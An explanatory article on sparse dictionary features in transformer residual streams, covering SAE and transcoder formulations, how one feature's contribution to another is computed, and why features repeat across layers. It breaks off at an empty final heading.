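# Sparse dictionary features in the residual stream: redundant contributors and faithful decomposition

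## The residual stream and the dictionaries trained on it

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research, researchers try to work out the steps by which a neural network turns an input into an output, using the network's weights and internal activity. For language models, one of their central tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a short list of "features". Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as Korean text or the word "panic". Researchers who have features for several depths of a model can ask which earlier features caused a later one. Several of the causes they find often mean the same thing, so it is unclear how many causes the later feature really had.

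### A running sum

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and that every block reads from and writes to.

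Write $x^{(L)}$ for the stream at one position as it enters layer $L$, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks of layer $l$. Then

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right)$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research runs, has 12 layers and a stream of 768 dimensions. As the stream enters layer 5 it is the embedding plus ten block outputs, eleven vectors in one sum.

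A vector that layer 1 adds is still a term of that sum at layer 5, and any later block can read it by projecting the stream onto the right direction. Its contribution remains unless a block in between writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, which would clear space for other information, and some attention heads show a similar pattern. Each block normalises the stream before reading it, which amounts to a fixed linear step apart from a scale factor that varies with the input.

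### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of components that share it. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and dozens of blocks may share the same stream. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once, but it makes single neurons and coordinates poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders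 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) reports that the coordinates of the residual stream were no easier to interpret than random directions.

An SAE is an attempt to recover the overlapping directions. It has one hidden layer, far wider than the stream: the dictionaries for GPT-2 small that Joseph Bloom (2024) released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* have 24,576 features each. For feature $i$ and an activation vector $x$,

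$$z_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad f_i = \sigma(z_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's encoder vector, $b_i$ a bias, $z_i$ the pre-activation, and $\sigma$ an activation function that sets most features to zero. The result $f_i$ is the feature's activation, and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. Whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. (Many versions subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding, which only changes the value of $b_i$.) Training adjusts all of these to minimise

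$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

where $S$ penalises the use of many features and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

Both 2023 papers used ReLU for $\sigma$, which keeps positive pre-activations and zeroes the rest, and the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty) for $S$. The L1 penalty depends on the size of the activations as well as their number, so it biases all of them downwards. Shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so implementations usually fix the decoder vectors at length one.

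Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced ReLU with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token. This sets the number of active features directly and needs no penalty. It also puts features in competition, since one with a respectable pre-activation drops to zero if $k$ others exceed it. In JumpReLU, the alternative of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, each feature has its own threshold $\theta_i$:

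$$\text{JumpReLU}(z_i) = z_i \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.3 becomes 0 and a pre-activation of 2 stays at 2. ReLU would leave both unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active features (the L0 penalty). This number changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training the threshold. They instead estimate the gradient of the average loss from pre-activations close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, their reconstructions were at least as good as TopK's at equal sparsity.

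A dictionary never captures all of the stream. In Bloom's dictionaries, the share of variance explained falls from 99.15% at layer 0, with about 12 features active per token, to 91.12% at layer 10, with about 54. Running GPT-2 small on the reconstructions raised its prediction loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. Figures like these can make a dictionary look better than it is. The largest one that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by zeroing the stream. Yet GPT-4 running on that dictionary's output predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An error that is small by one measure can evidently contain a good deal of information that the model uses.

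Researchers have also not settled whether a model is fundamentally built out of such features. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic, and allow that features may be a convenient description after the fact. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy changed smoothly, and no setting stood out as the natural one. They took this as some evidence, though not proof, that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

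### Two vectors per feature

The encoder vector $e_i$ detects a feature and the decoder vector $d_i$ writes it back. Cunningham and colleagues used the same vector for both because they expected the detecting and defining directions to be nearly identical. Sharing one vector also halves the memory. Bricken and colleagues let the two vectors differ and found that the learned vectors did differ, in a useful way.

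A feature's encoder vector can differ from the direction it detects because it also has to avoid responding to other features. Suppose two features have the true directions $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and only the first is present, so $x = g_1$. If the second feature uses $g_2$ as its encoder vector, its pre-activation is $g_2 \cdot x = 0.8$ even though the feature is absent. The encoder vector $e_2 = (0, 5/3)$ avoids this, giving 0 on $g_1$ and 1 on $g_2$, but its cosine similarity with $g_2$ is only 0.6. A real dictionary has far too many features for each encoder vector to be perpendicular to all the other directions, so biases and thresholds have to suppress the remaining false activations.

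In trained dictionaries, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors often point in different directions. In a replication published alongside the article by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two. The article describes three features for different kinds of base64 string (a way of encoding binary data as text). Their decoder vectors are close together, but their encoder vectors are further apart, which keeps one feature's activity from triggering the others. Two features can write almost the same thing into the stream and still fire on different tokens, so comparing only their decoder vectors can make them look more alike than they are.

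### State dictionaries and write dictionaries

An SAE can learn from activations at several places in the model. A *state dictionary* learns from the residual stream at one layer, as Bloom's do. A *write dictionary* learns from the output of one block, $a^{(l)}$ or $m^{(l)}$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained both kinds at three depths of Gemma 2 9B. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that an SAE's features depend on which of these activations it learned from, even within one layer.

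A write dictionary describes only what one block adds to the residual stream, so its features are easier to trace to a source. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. One layer-9 feature, for the next item in a sequence, relied heavily on a single attention head that earlier work had identified as performing that function.

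A state dictionary has to describe everything in the stream so far, whichever block wrote it. If layer 1 writes a piece of information and nothing removes it, the dictionaries for layers 2, 3, 4 and 5 all need an entry for it, because each learns separately to reconstruct its own layer. Block outputs are separate terms that add up to the stream, but successive states overlap. For example, $x^{(4)}$ is $x^{(3)}$ plus two block outputs, so a full description of one repeats much of a full description of the other.

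*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows roughly how far the repetition extends by applying a dictionary trained at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, unchanged, to other layers. The dictionary leaves 0.14 of the variance unexplained at layer 8, 0.30 at layer 7 and 0.25 at layer 9, so most of it still fits one layer away. At layer 4 the unexplained variance is 0.77. At layer 10 it reaches 1.38, which is worse than always guessing the average vector, and a feature that fired on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 fires on 84–99% of them. Neighbouring states are therefore similar, but the differences accumulate across layers and can grow abruptly. For this reason, some newer dictionaries are trained on several layers together, though separate ones are still in common use. For example, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies a different pre-trained SAE at every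 layer of GPT-2, Gemma and Llama models.

A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary that takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to follow features through MLP blocks, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each.

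### How a feature gets its label

Training produces unnamed vectors, which researchers can label afterwards by examining what activates each feature and which tokens it promotes. To find what activates a feature, they run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what those passages share. To find which tokens it promotes, they multiply its decoder vector by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts the final stream into a score for every possible next token. The feature directly promotes the highest-scoring tokens.

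Each dictionary has tens of thousands of features, so researchers leave much of the labelling to another language model. Cunningham and colleagues followed a procedure from OpenAI. They recorded a feature's activation on 64-token fragments of web text and selected the 20 fragments with the highest values. They gave GPT-4 five of these, with the activation marked on each token, and it wrote a label describing the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the feature's activations on ten other fragments, five highly active and five random. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For the first five features of one layer-1 dictionary, the scores ranged from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (the number 5, along with some names and nouns).

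An explanation can score highly and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every instance of "stop" scores well for this feature, because the score depends far more on catching true cases than on avoiding false ones. They expect this problem to get worse as larger dictionaries yield more specific features. Layer depth matters too. In two Gemma 2 models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features in the first half of the layers tend to match the tokens that activate them, while those in the last third match the tokens they promote. Features in between matched neither well. A label drawn from top activating examples is therefore more reliable for an early feature than for a late one.

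### One feature and its earlier copies

Feature 21017 in Bloom's layer-5 dictionary for GPT-2 small is easy to label. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues dictionary features, gives two machine-written descriptions, "words related to the concept of panic" and a narrower one about occurrences of the word itself. The feature is active on 0.014% of tokens and promotes "Panic", "hysteria" and "disorder".

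Suppose a researcher wants to know what made a panic feature fire. The dictionaries for layers 0 through 4 each have one. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) reports that each one's activations correlate at 0.97 or higher with those of its successor in the next layer. The layer-0 feature reads the stream before any block has run, when the stream holds only the embedding, so it can respond to little besides the token. Its Neuronpedia entry lists "panic" as by far the most strongly promoted token, with "panicked" and "hysteria" further down.

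The labels partly disguise the repetition. The embedding probably put one fact about one word into the stream, and each dictionary has its own feature for that fact, but the features are described differently. For the layer-3 copy, Neuronpedia has one description about fear or distress and another about the word "panic". Balcells and colleagues list the layer-4 copy as being about "a sense of urgency or crisis". A reader could therefore mistake distress and urgency for separate influences that converge on panic. The layer-5 feature has five upstream contributors if we count dictionary entries, but may have only one if we count by meaning, so any figure for how much of its activation the top few contributors explain depends on the counting method.

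## What it means for one feature to contribute to another

Whether the layer-5 panic feature has one cause or five depends on what counts as a contribution. A feature's pre-activation is a dot product with the residual stream. A dictionary rewrites the stream as a sum, so the dot product splits into one term for each upstream feature, and that term is usually defined as the upstream feature's contribution.

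Call the target feature $t$ and the vector it reads $x$. Substituting an upstream dictionary's description of $x$, error included, into the target's pre-activation $z_t = e_t \cdot x + b_t$ gives

$$z_t = \sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_t) \;+\; e_t \cdot \varepsilon \;+\; \left(e_t \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b_t\right)$$

Upstream feature $i$ contributes $f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_t)$, which is how active the feature is times how well the direction it writes lines up with the direction the target detects. The reconstruction error also contributes, although nobody can label it. The last bracketed term is a constant.

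Suppose three upstream features have activations of 4, 3 and 2, and the dot products of their decoder vectors with the target's encoder vector are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. They contribute 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6, for a total of 3.8. If there is no reconstruction error and the constant terms add −0.8, the target's pre-activation is 3.0. A fourth feature with an activation of 10 would contribute nothing if its decoder vector were perpendicular to the target's encoder vector.

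Contributions can also be negative, so a single positive one can exceed the target feature's whole activation. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a GPT-2 small feature that is active inside square brackets, using a string of digits with one pair of brackets nested in another. An opening-bracket feature contributed 104.1% of the target's activation at the first digit they examined and 102.6% inside the inner brackets. Just after the inner brackets closed, it contributed 314.2%, because a closing-bracket feature was by then subtracting a large amount.

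The activation $f_i$ depends on the input, but the dot product $d_i \cdot e_t$ is fixed once training ends, so researchers can look for a feature's possible causes without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues did this with token embeddings in place of decoder vectors. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest dot products were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and they concluded that it fires on European surnames, mainly Polish ones. The dot product is a less reliable guide between pairs of features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined the largest such weights into a feature that promotes the names of games, and found that many came from features with no clear connection to games. Millions of features share one stream, so two that are never active together can still have a large dot product by chance.

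The formula accounts for a feature's value before the activation function is applied. With ReLU, this pre-activation equals the activation whenever the feature is active. For TopK dictionaries, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the formula only to features that TopK selected on the given input. The contributions then explain how strongly a selected feature fired, but not why TopK selected it, because selection also depends on the pre-activations of all the other features.

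### Freezing attention and normalisation

So far the upstream dictionary and the target have shared one vector, but usually several blocks lie between them. An upstream feature's output reaches the target unchanged along the residual stream, and the formula applies to that path as it stands. The output may also reach the target through an attention head, possibly from an earlier position in the text.

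A head's output at position $p$ is $\sum_q A_{pq} W_{OV}\, x_q$, where $x_q$ is the normalised stream at position $q$, $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix, and the attention pattern $A_{pq}$ is the weight that position $p$ gives to position $q$. The pattern also depends on the stream, so doubling an upstream feature's activation would give the head more to copy and might also change where it attends. Researchers therefore treat the pattern that the model computed on the input as a constant, a practice that goes back to Elhage and colleagues. Apart from the normalisation, an upstream feature at position $q$ then contributes $f_i\, A_{pq}\,(W_{OV}\, d_i)\cdot e_t$ through that head. For example, if the feature's activation is 4, the attention weight is 0.5, and the dot product is 0.6, the contribution is 1.2.

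Normalisation needs similar treatment because it divides by the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, which also depends on the stream. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) hold the standard deviation at the value it took on the input. This leaves the result unchanged and lets them apply the same scaling to each term of the sum.

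The normalisation scale has to be computed from the whole vector. If two features write (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the normalisation divides by length, their sum (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Normalised separately, the features become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1), so the second feature's contribution is no longer larger than the first's. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) normalises features one at a time when it estimates their effect on attention, and acknowledges that this is an approximation.

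With both quantities frozen, the direct effects are exact for that input, but as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out, they omit a feature's effects on the attention patterns, which can be the most important part. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their method correctly traced the prediction "Sally" to the earlier word "Sally", but this doesn't explain how the model found that word. The model had to use the fact that "Aunt" came before it, and this step happens in the attention pattern.

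An attention score can also be split into terms for pairs of features, because before softmax it is a product of two streams, one from each position. Ge and colleagues used this to explain why, in a prompt where "WebM" appears twice, a head at the second "Web" attended to the first "M". The leading pairs joined a "Web" feature at the current position to a feature at the first "M" indicating that the previous token was "Web". However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. He and colleagues add that their decomposition handles one score at a time, although softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the scores.

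Even when the attention pattern is frozen, one feature can affect another through many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained further to use sparse attention. The sparse version needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attention-mediated link between two features.

### Crossing an MLP

An MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Because of the nonlinear step, matrix multiplication alone can't give one feature's contribution to another through the block. Researchers have two main ways to handle this.

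He and colleagues introduced the first, which they call Approximate Direct Contribution, in a study of Othello-GPT. This is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Their version had six layers, 1.2 million parameters and a stream of 128 dimensions, and they trained a write dictionary on each block's output. The method relies on the fact that common activation functions can be written as $u \cdot g(u)$, the neuron's input times a gate. For ReLU the gate is 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues freeze each gate at its value on the input and let the other factor vary:

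$$\text{ADC}_{i \to t} = e_t \cdot W_{\text{out}}\left[\left(W_{\text{in}}\, f_i d_i\right) \odot g\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\, x\right)\right]$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the block's two matrices, $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron, and the target feature belongs to the dictionary for the block's output. If one feature adds 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another adds −1, the neuron outputs 2, and the method attributes 3 of that output to the first feature and −1 to the second.

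In Othello, a player captures the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of the player's own. One target feature in the second MLP represented a disc that had just changed colour in this way. Its three largest contributors were attention features for three consecutive moves, whose discs lay on one line. The attention heads had supplied the discs' colours (own, opponent's, own), which gave the MLP enough information to compute that the middle disc had flipped.

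The method fails to credit a feature that acts by switching a neuron off. Suppose a ReLU neuron lowers the target whenever it is active. One feature adds 1 to its input and a second adds −3, so the neuron stays inactive. The second feature helps the target by preventing the neuron from firing, but the method assigns it no contribution because the frozen gate is 0. He and colleagues suspect that something like this caused one of their failures, in which the method attributed a target mostly to two constant bias terms. A neuron that computes "a or b" as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ would have that effect. Removing features one at a time doesn't reveal their contributions when both are present, because either one is enough.

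To check their method, He and colleagues listed the five most important upstream features for each of 180 highly active MLP features, once with the method and once by removing upstream features and rerunning the block. The overlap between the two lists (shared features divided by all features on either list) averaged 0.68, about the same as when two lists of five share four features. Freezing the gates therefore seems to find most of the main contributors, but any single entry could be wrong.

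The second way is to replace the MLP with a transcoder. In the exact model, the effect of an upstream feature on something past the MLP passes through every neuron, and the strength of the connection changes with the input. A transcoder's features read the MLP's input directly, so the basic formula applies to them, and the dot product is again a fixed number if we ignore the normalisation scale. Each active transcoder feature then writes its decoder vector to the stream. Ge and colleagues, who developed transcoders at about the same time as Dunefsky and colleagues, emphasise that tracing these connections doesn't require approximating a nonlinear function. However, the transcoder only approximates the MLP, and it leaves an error term wherever their outputs differ.

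Replacing the nonlinear steps with linear ones remains a serious alternative. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this method to trace Llama 3 without a transcoder. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviours it studied almost completely, and dictionary features lost their earlier sparsity advantage over neurons.

### Edge weights in attribution graphs

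Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, combined these steps into a single number for each pair of features. An attribution graph is a map of one model run. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs, and each edge is a direct contribution from one node to another. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge weight is

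$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{(\ell)}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

The formula sums over layers because Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to the MLP outputs of several layers. The vector $d_s^{(\ell)}$ is what feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, for each layer from its own, $\ell_s$, to the one just before the target's, $\ell_t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ maps that vector to what arrives where the target reads. It adds up all the routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and includes the frozen normalisation scales. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses an ordinary transcoder at each layer, so each feature writes only once and the sum has a single term. When the residual stream is the sole route, $J$ only rescales the vector, and apart from that scale the edge weight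 is again $f_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$. In the worked example, the first feature contributed 4 × 0.5. If an attention head carried a further 0.1 per unit of activation to the target, that feature's edge weight would be 4 × 0.6, or 2.4.

$J$ excludes routes through the MLPs in between because those MLPs have their own transcoder features, which are separate nodes in the graph. An influence that passes through one of these features therefore appears as a path of two edges. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same construction to a diffusion model, again with fixed attention, fixed normalisation denominators, and a transcoder plus its stored error in place of each MLP.

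### One complete cut

Contributions add up to the right total only if the chosen contributors count each part of the target's input exactly once. Suppose the embedding of the word "panic" adds a direction to the stream, nothing removes it, and it contributes 2.0 to a target at layer 5. The state dictionaries at layers 3 and 4 each have a panic feature that contributes 2.0, because both features describe the same vector. Adding these two contributions gives 4.0, and adding all five from layers 0 to 4 gives 10.0, although the vector contributes only 2.0 to the target.

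An additive account therefore needs one complete cut through the model, which is a set of contributors that every influence on the target passes through exactly once. The set can be every feature of a single earlier state dictionary, along with that dictionary's error and constants, at all positions attention could draw on, with their effects traced through the blocks in between. It can also be everything written to the stream up to the target, meaning the embeddings and the output of every attention and MLP block, split into features. The total should not combine states from several layers, because that would count the same influence more than once.

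Mixed cuts are possible, but they must avoid counting a contribution twice. For a target at layer 5, a researcher could list the layer-3 state features alongside the features of the four block outputs written since. The researcher would then credit the layer-3 features only with what reaches the target along the residual stream, because the rest is already counted under the block outputs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where they trained dictionaries on both the block outputs and the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. When they computed an edge from one state to the next, they subtracted the part that runs through the attention and MLP features in between.

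Chains of causes can also lead to double counting. Ge and colleagues prove that in their linear graphs, the target's activation equals the sum of the attributions of the starting nodes, which have no inputs of their own, such as embeddings and error terms. A feature partway along a path only passes on what it received from these nodes, so including it in the sum would count that amount twice. Ameisen and colleagues warn of a similar problem with interventions, where adding a cross-layer feature's decoder vector at each layer during a run can count its effect more than once.

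A correct cut still leaves several contributors with the same meaning. On the "WebM" prompt, Ge and colleagues traced a feature that predicts a repeated capital letter. One first-layer MLP feature for "M" contributed 35.0% of its activation. Seven more features, from several attention and MLP blocks, contributed another 33.0%, and these also indicated either "M" or a single capital letter. All eight features write separately, so nothing was counted twice, but a reader would find much the same explanation in each label.

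He and colleagues saw this in Othello-GPT as well. The top three contributors to one board-state feature together covered all six squares it represents but accounted for only a small part of its activation, and most of the remaining contributors had the same or nearly the same meaning. Some of this may be because the dictionaries were not very sparse. In the later MLPs, the number of active features sometimes came close to 128, the dimension of the residual stream.

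### Whether to train on writes or on states

He and colleagues recommend write dictionaries and object to both ways of building state dictionaries. They argue that the stream changes too much between layers for the features of a single shared dictionary to stay reliable. Training a separate dictionary for each layer means that a block's input and output are described with unrelated sets of features, which must be matched before one description can be subtracted from the other to find what the block added. Write dictionaries don't need this matching because each feature already belongs to the block that wrote it.

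*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) makes the opposite choice. A vision transformer cuts an image into hundreds of patches and treats each as a token, so a graph that traced attention between all of them would be too large to read. The residual replacement model trains a TopK state dictionary at every layer, averages each feature over the patches, and draws edges only between neighbouring layers. Its explanations are short. For a Granny Smith apple, the circuit starts with features for the colour green, adds round shapes at layer 6 and round fruit at layer 8, and reaches a Granny Smith feature at layer 9, which persists to the end.

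These edges come from attribution patching and are not contributions in the sense of the formula. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much an upstream feature changes the model's final output through a given downstream feature. The gradients pass through the attention and MLP blocks, so the estimate includes the blocks' influence, but the circuit doesn't show what either block did. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* names this as a limitation. Its circuits still recovered 94.1% of the class score in a standard vision transformer, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features.

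State dictionaries also make it easy to check whether a feature is new at its layer or carried over from the previous layer. In the Granny Smith circuit, the strongest edges between neighbouring layers mostly joined the features with the most similar decoder vectors, which suggests that many of these edges track one feature along the stream. An exception was a layer-4 target with two upstream features of similar edge weight. Their decoder vectors had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the target's, and the two combined had a similarity of 0.62.

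Two near copies could not have produced that rise. If the combination is the plain sum of two unit-length decoder vectors, these figures imply that the cosine similarity between the upstream features is only about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular and each supplies a different part of the target. The case for composition is still modest, because one other layer-3 feature reached 0.68 by itself, closer than the pair, and similar directions alone do not establish a contribution. Contribution also depends on the target's encoder vector and on how active the upstream features are.

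The write dictionary seems better for dividing up one target's activation, because its terms can be added together and each has a known source. A state dictionary makes it easier to follow how a representation develops, provided its layers are not added together.

### Attribution, ablation and correlation

A feature's contribution is its term in the sum that made up the target's pre-activation on one run. How much the target would fall if the upstream feature were absent is a separate question, which ablation answers. He et al. distinguish two versions of ablation. In direct ablation, the researcher removes a feature's term from what the target's block reads and leaves everything else alone. Where the path is linear, the pre-activation falls by exactly the contribution. In the worked example, removing the first feature lowers it from 3.0 to 1.0. The activation can fall further. If the target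 is a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.5, a pre-activation of 1.0 is below the threshold, so removing a contribution of 2.0 lowers the activation from 3.0 to zero.

In causal ablation, the researcher removes the feature and lets the model recompute every later step. Attention patterns can then change, and other components may compensate for the loss (the hydra effect). A feature can therefore have a large contribution and a small ablation effect. A feature that works mainly by directing attention can have a small contribution and a large ablation effect. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" when the text already supplies the N. The word "National" had almost no influence in their graph, and they suspect that its main role was to shape attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

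Marks and colleagues define a feature's effect by intervention, as the change in the model's output when the feature is set to another value. Testing every feature this way would be slow, so they estimate the effects from gradients. A single gradient gave accurate estimates for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they averaged gradients at ten points between the feature's original value and its new one. In practice, contributions agree fairly well with ablations. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, influence scores that add up all paths between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation.

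Correlation is weaker evidence than either. Two features can fire on exactly the same tokens while one contributes nothing to the other, because the first writes in a direction that the second doesn't read. The high correlation between panic features in neighbouring layers doesn't by itself show whether the stream carries a direction forward or each layer computes it afresh. Correlation can also affect measures of contribution. To filter out accidental connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the fixed weight between two features by a measure of how strongly they are active together. This made the list of connections much easier to interpret, but some pairs with very small weights still ranked high, mainly because they often fire together.

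## The same feature at layer after layer

The panic features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small fire together almost perfectly, and at least three processes could explain this. The simplest is passive carrying, in which one block or the embedding writes a direction, nothing removes it, and the dictionary at each later layer learns an entry for it. Another is reinforcement, in which later blocks read a direction already in the stream and write more of it. A third is gradual construction, in which each block alters the representation a little, so neighbouring layers have nearly the same feature but distant layers have noticeably different ones.

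An early block might write a direction with strength 2. Under passive carrying, its strength is still 2 at layer 5. Under reinforcement, the MLPs at layers 3 and 4 might add 1 and 0.5, so three blocks together give it a strength of 3.5 at layer 5. Under gradual construction, the direction itself turns. If it turns 20 degrees per layer, its cosine similarity from one layer to the next is 0.94, but after four layers it has turned 80 degrees and its similarity to the original is 0.17.

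These processes need different treatment in a list of contributors. A complete cut counts a passively carried direction once. When several blocks reinforce a direction, even a complete cut contains several contributors with the same meaning, because each of those blocks wrote it. When a feature is constructed gradually, merging the whole chain into one feature would hide the change along it, which may be what the researcher wants to explain.

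### A closing-parenthesis feature and its causes

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found this kind of repetition while tracing the causes of a last-layer feature in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. The feature is active inside parentheses and promotes versions of the closing parenthesis.

They found the target's maximum activation over their dataset and sampled 20 contexts in which it reached at least half that value. They then ablated the previous layer's features one at a time, reran the model each time, and ranked the features by how much the target's activation fell. They repeated the procedure on the most important features to build a tree that runs back through the layers. Many features in the tree corresponded to similar things at different layers and often pointed in similar directions.

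Each link in the tree comes from an intervention, so the tree is better evidence of dependence than correlation would be, but it is a single example. Ablation also can't show here whether the stream passively carries the early copy forward or a later block reinforces it. Removing the early copy lowers the target in both cases, because it takes the direction out of the stream and also removes what a later block would have read before writing more of it.

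### Pass-through features in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through GPT-2 small, using Bloom's state dictionaries for the model. For each of the 11 pairs of neighbouring layers, they compared every feature in one layer's dictionary with every feature in the other's, more than six billion feature pairs in all.

They used four measures of similarity. Pearson correlation compares the two features' activation values across tokens. The other three only need to know when each feature is on, which they defined as reaching at least 20% of its maximum activation. If $U$ is the set of tokens on which the upstream feature is on, and $D$ the set for the downstream feature, then

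$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup D|}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|D|}$$

If the upstream feature fires on 100 tokens and the downstream feature fires on 60 of those and no others, necessity is 1 because the downstream feature never fires without the upstream one. Sufficiency and the Jaccard similarity are both 0.6 because the upstream feature fires alone on the other 40 tokens.

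Features fire so rarely that sample size is a concern. Between layers 4 and 5, about 86% of the feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in the 10 million tokens. But recomputing the correlations on 100 million tokens changed them by an average of 0.00019, so more text would probably not have changed the overall results.

A feature counts as passed through if some feature in the next layer correlates with it at 0.95 or more. It disappears if it has no such successor, and it appears if it has no such predecessor. The panic feature is passed through at every step from layer 0 to layer 5, and the layer-5 feature correlates at 0.96 with a feature in layer 6. Balcells and colleagues think such features probably correspond to directions that the residual stream carries forward, and remark that these features take up dictionary entries without adding information.

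Even when each feature in a chain closely matches the next, the first and last may match less closely. Correlation behaves like the cosine of an angle, and the angles between successive features can add up. The five links from layer 0 to layer 5 have correlations of 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, which guarantee only that the first and last panic features correlate at about 0.64 or more. The true figure is probably much higher, since the word "panic" activates all of them, but for a less obvious chain a researcher would have to compare the ends directly.

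Most features are less persistent than the panic feature. More than half appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. If every feature had an independent 50% chance of being matched at each step, only about 3% would last for five steps. Yet when Balcells and colleagues clustered closely linked features, the simple groups were often long chains with one feature per layer. Some features, perhaps those for a single word, therefore seem to persist across many layers while others turn over quickly.

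### What happens to a feature that disappears

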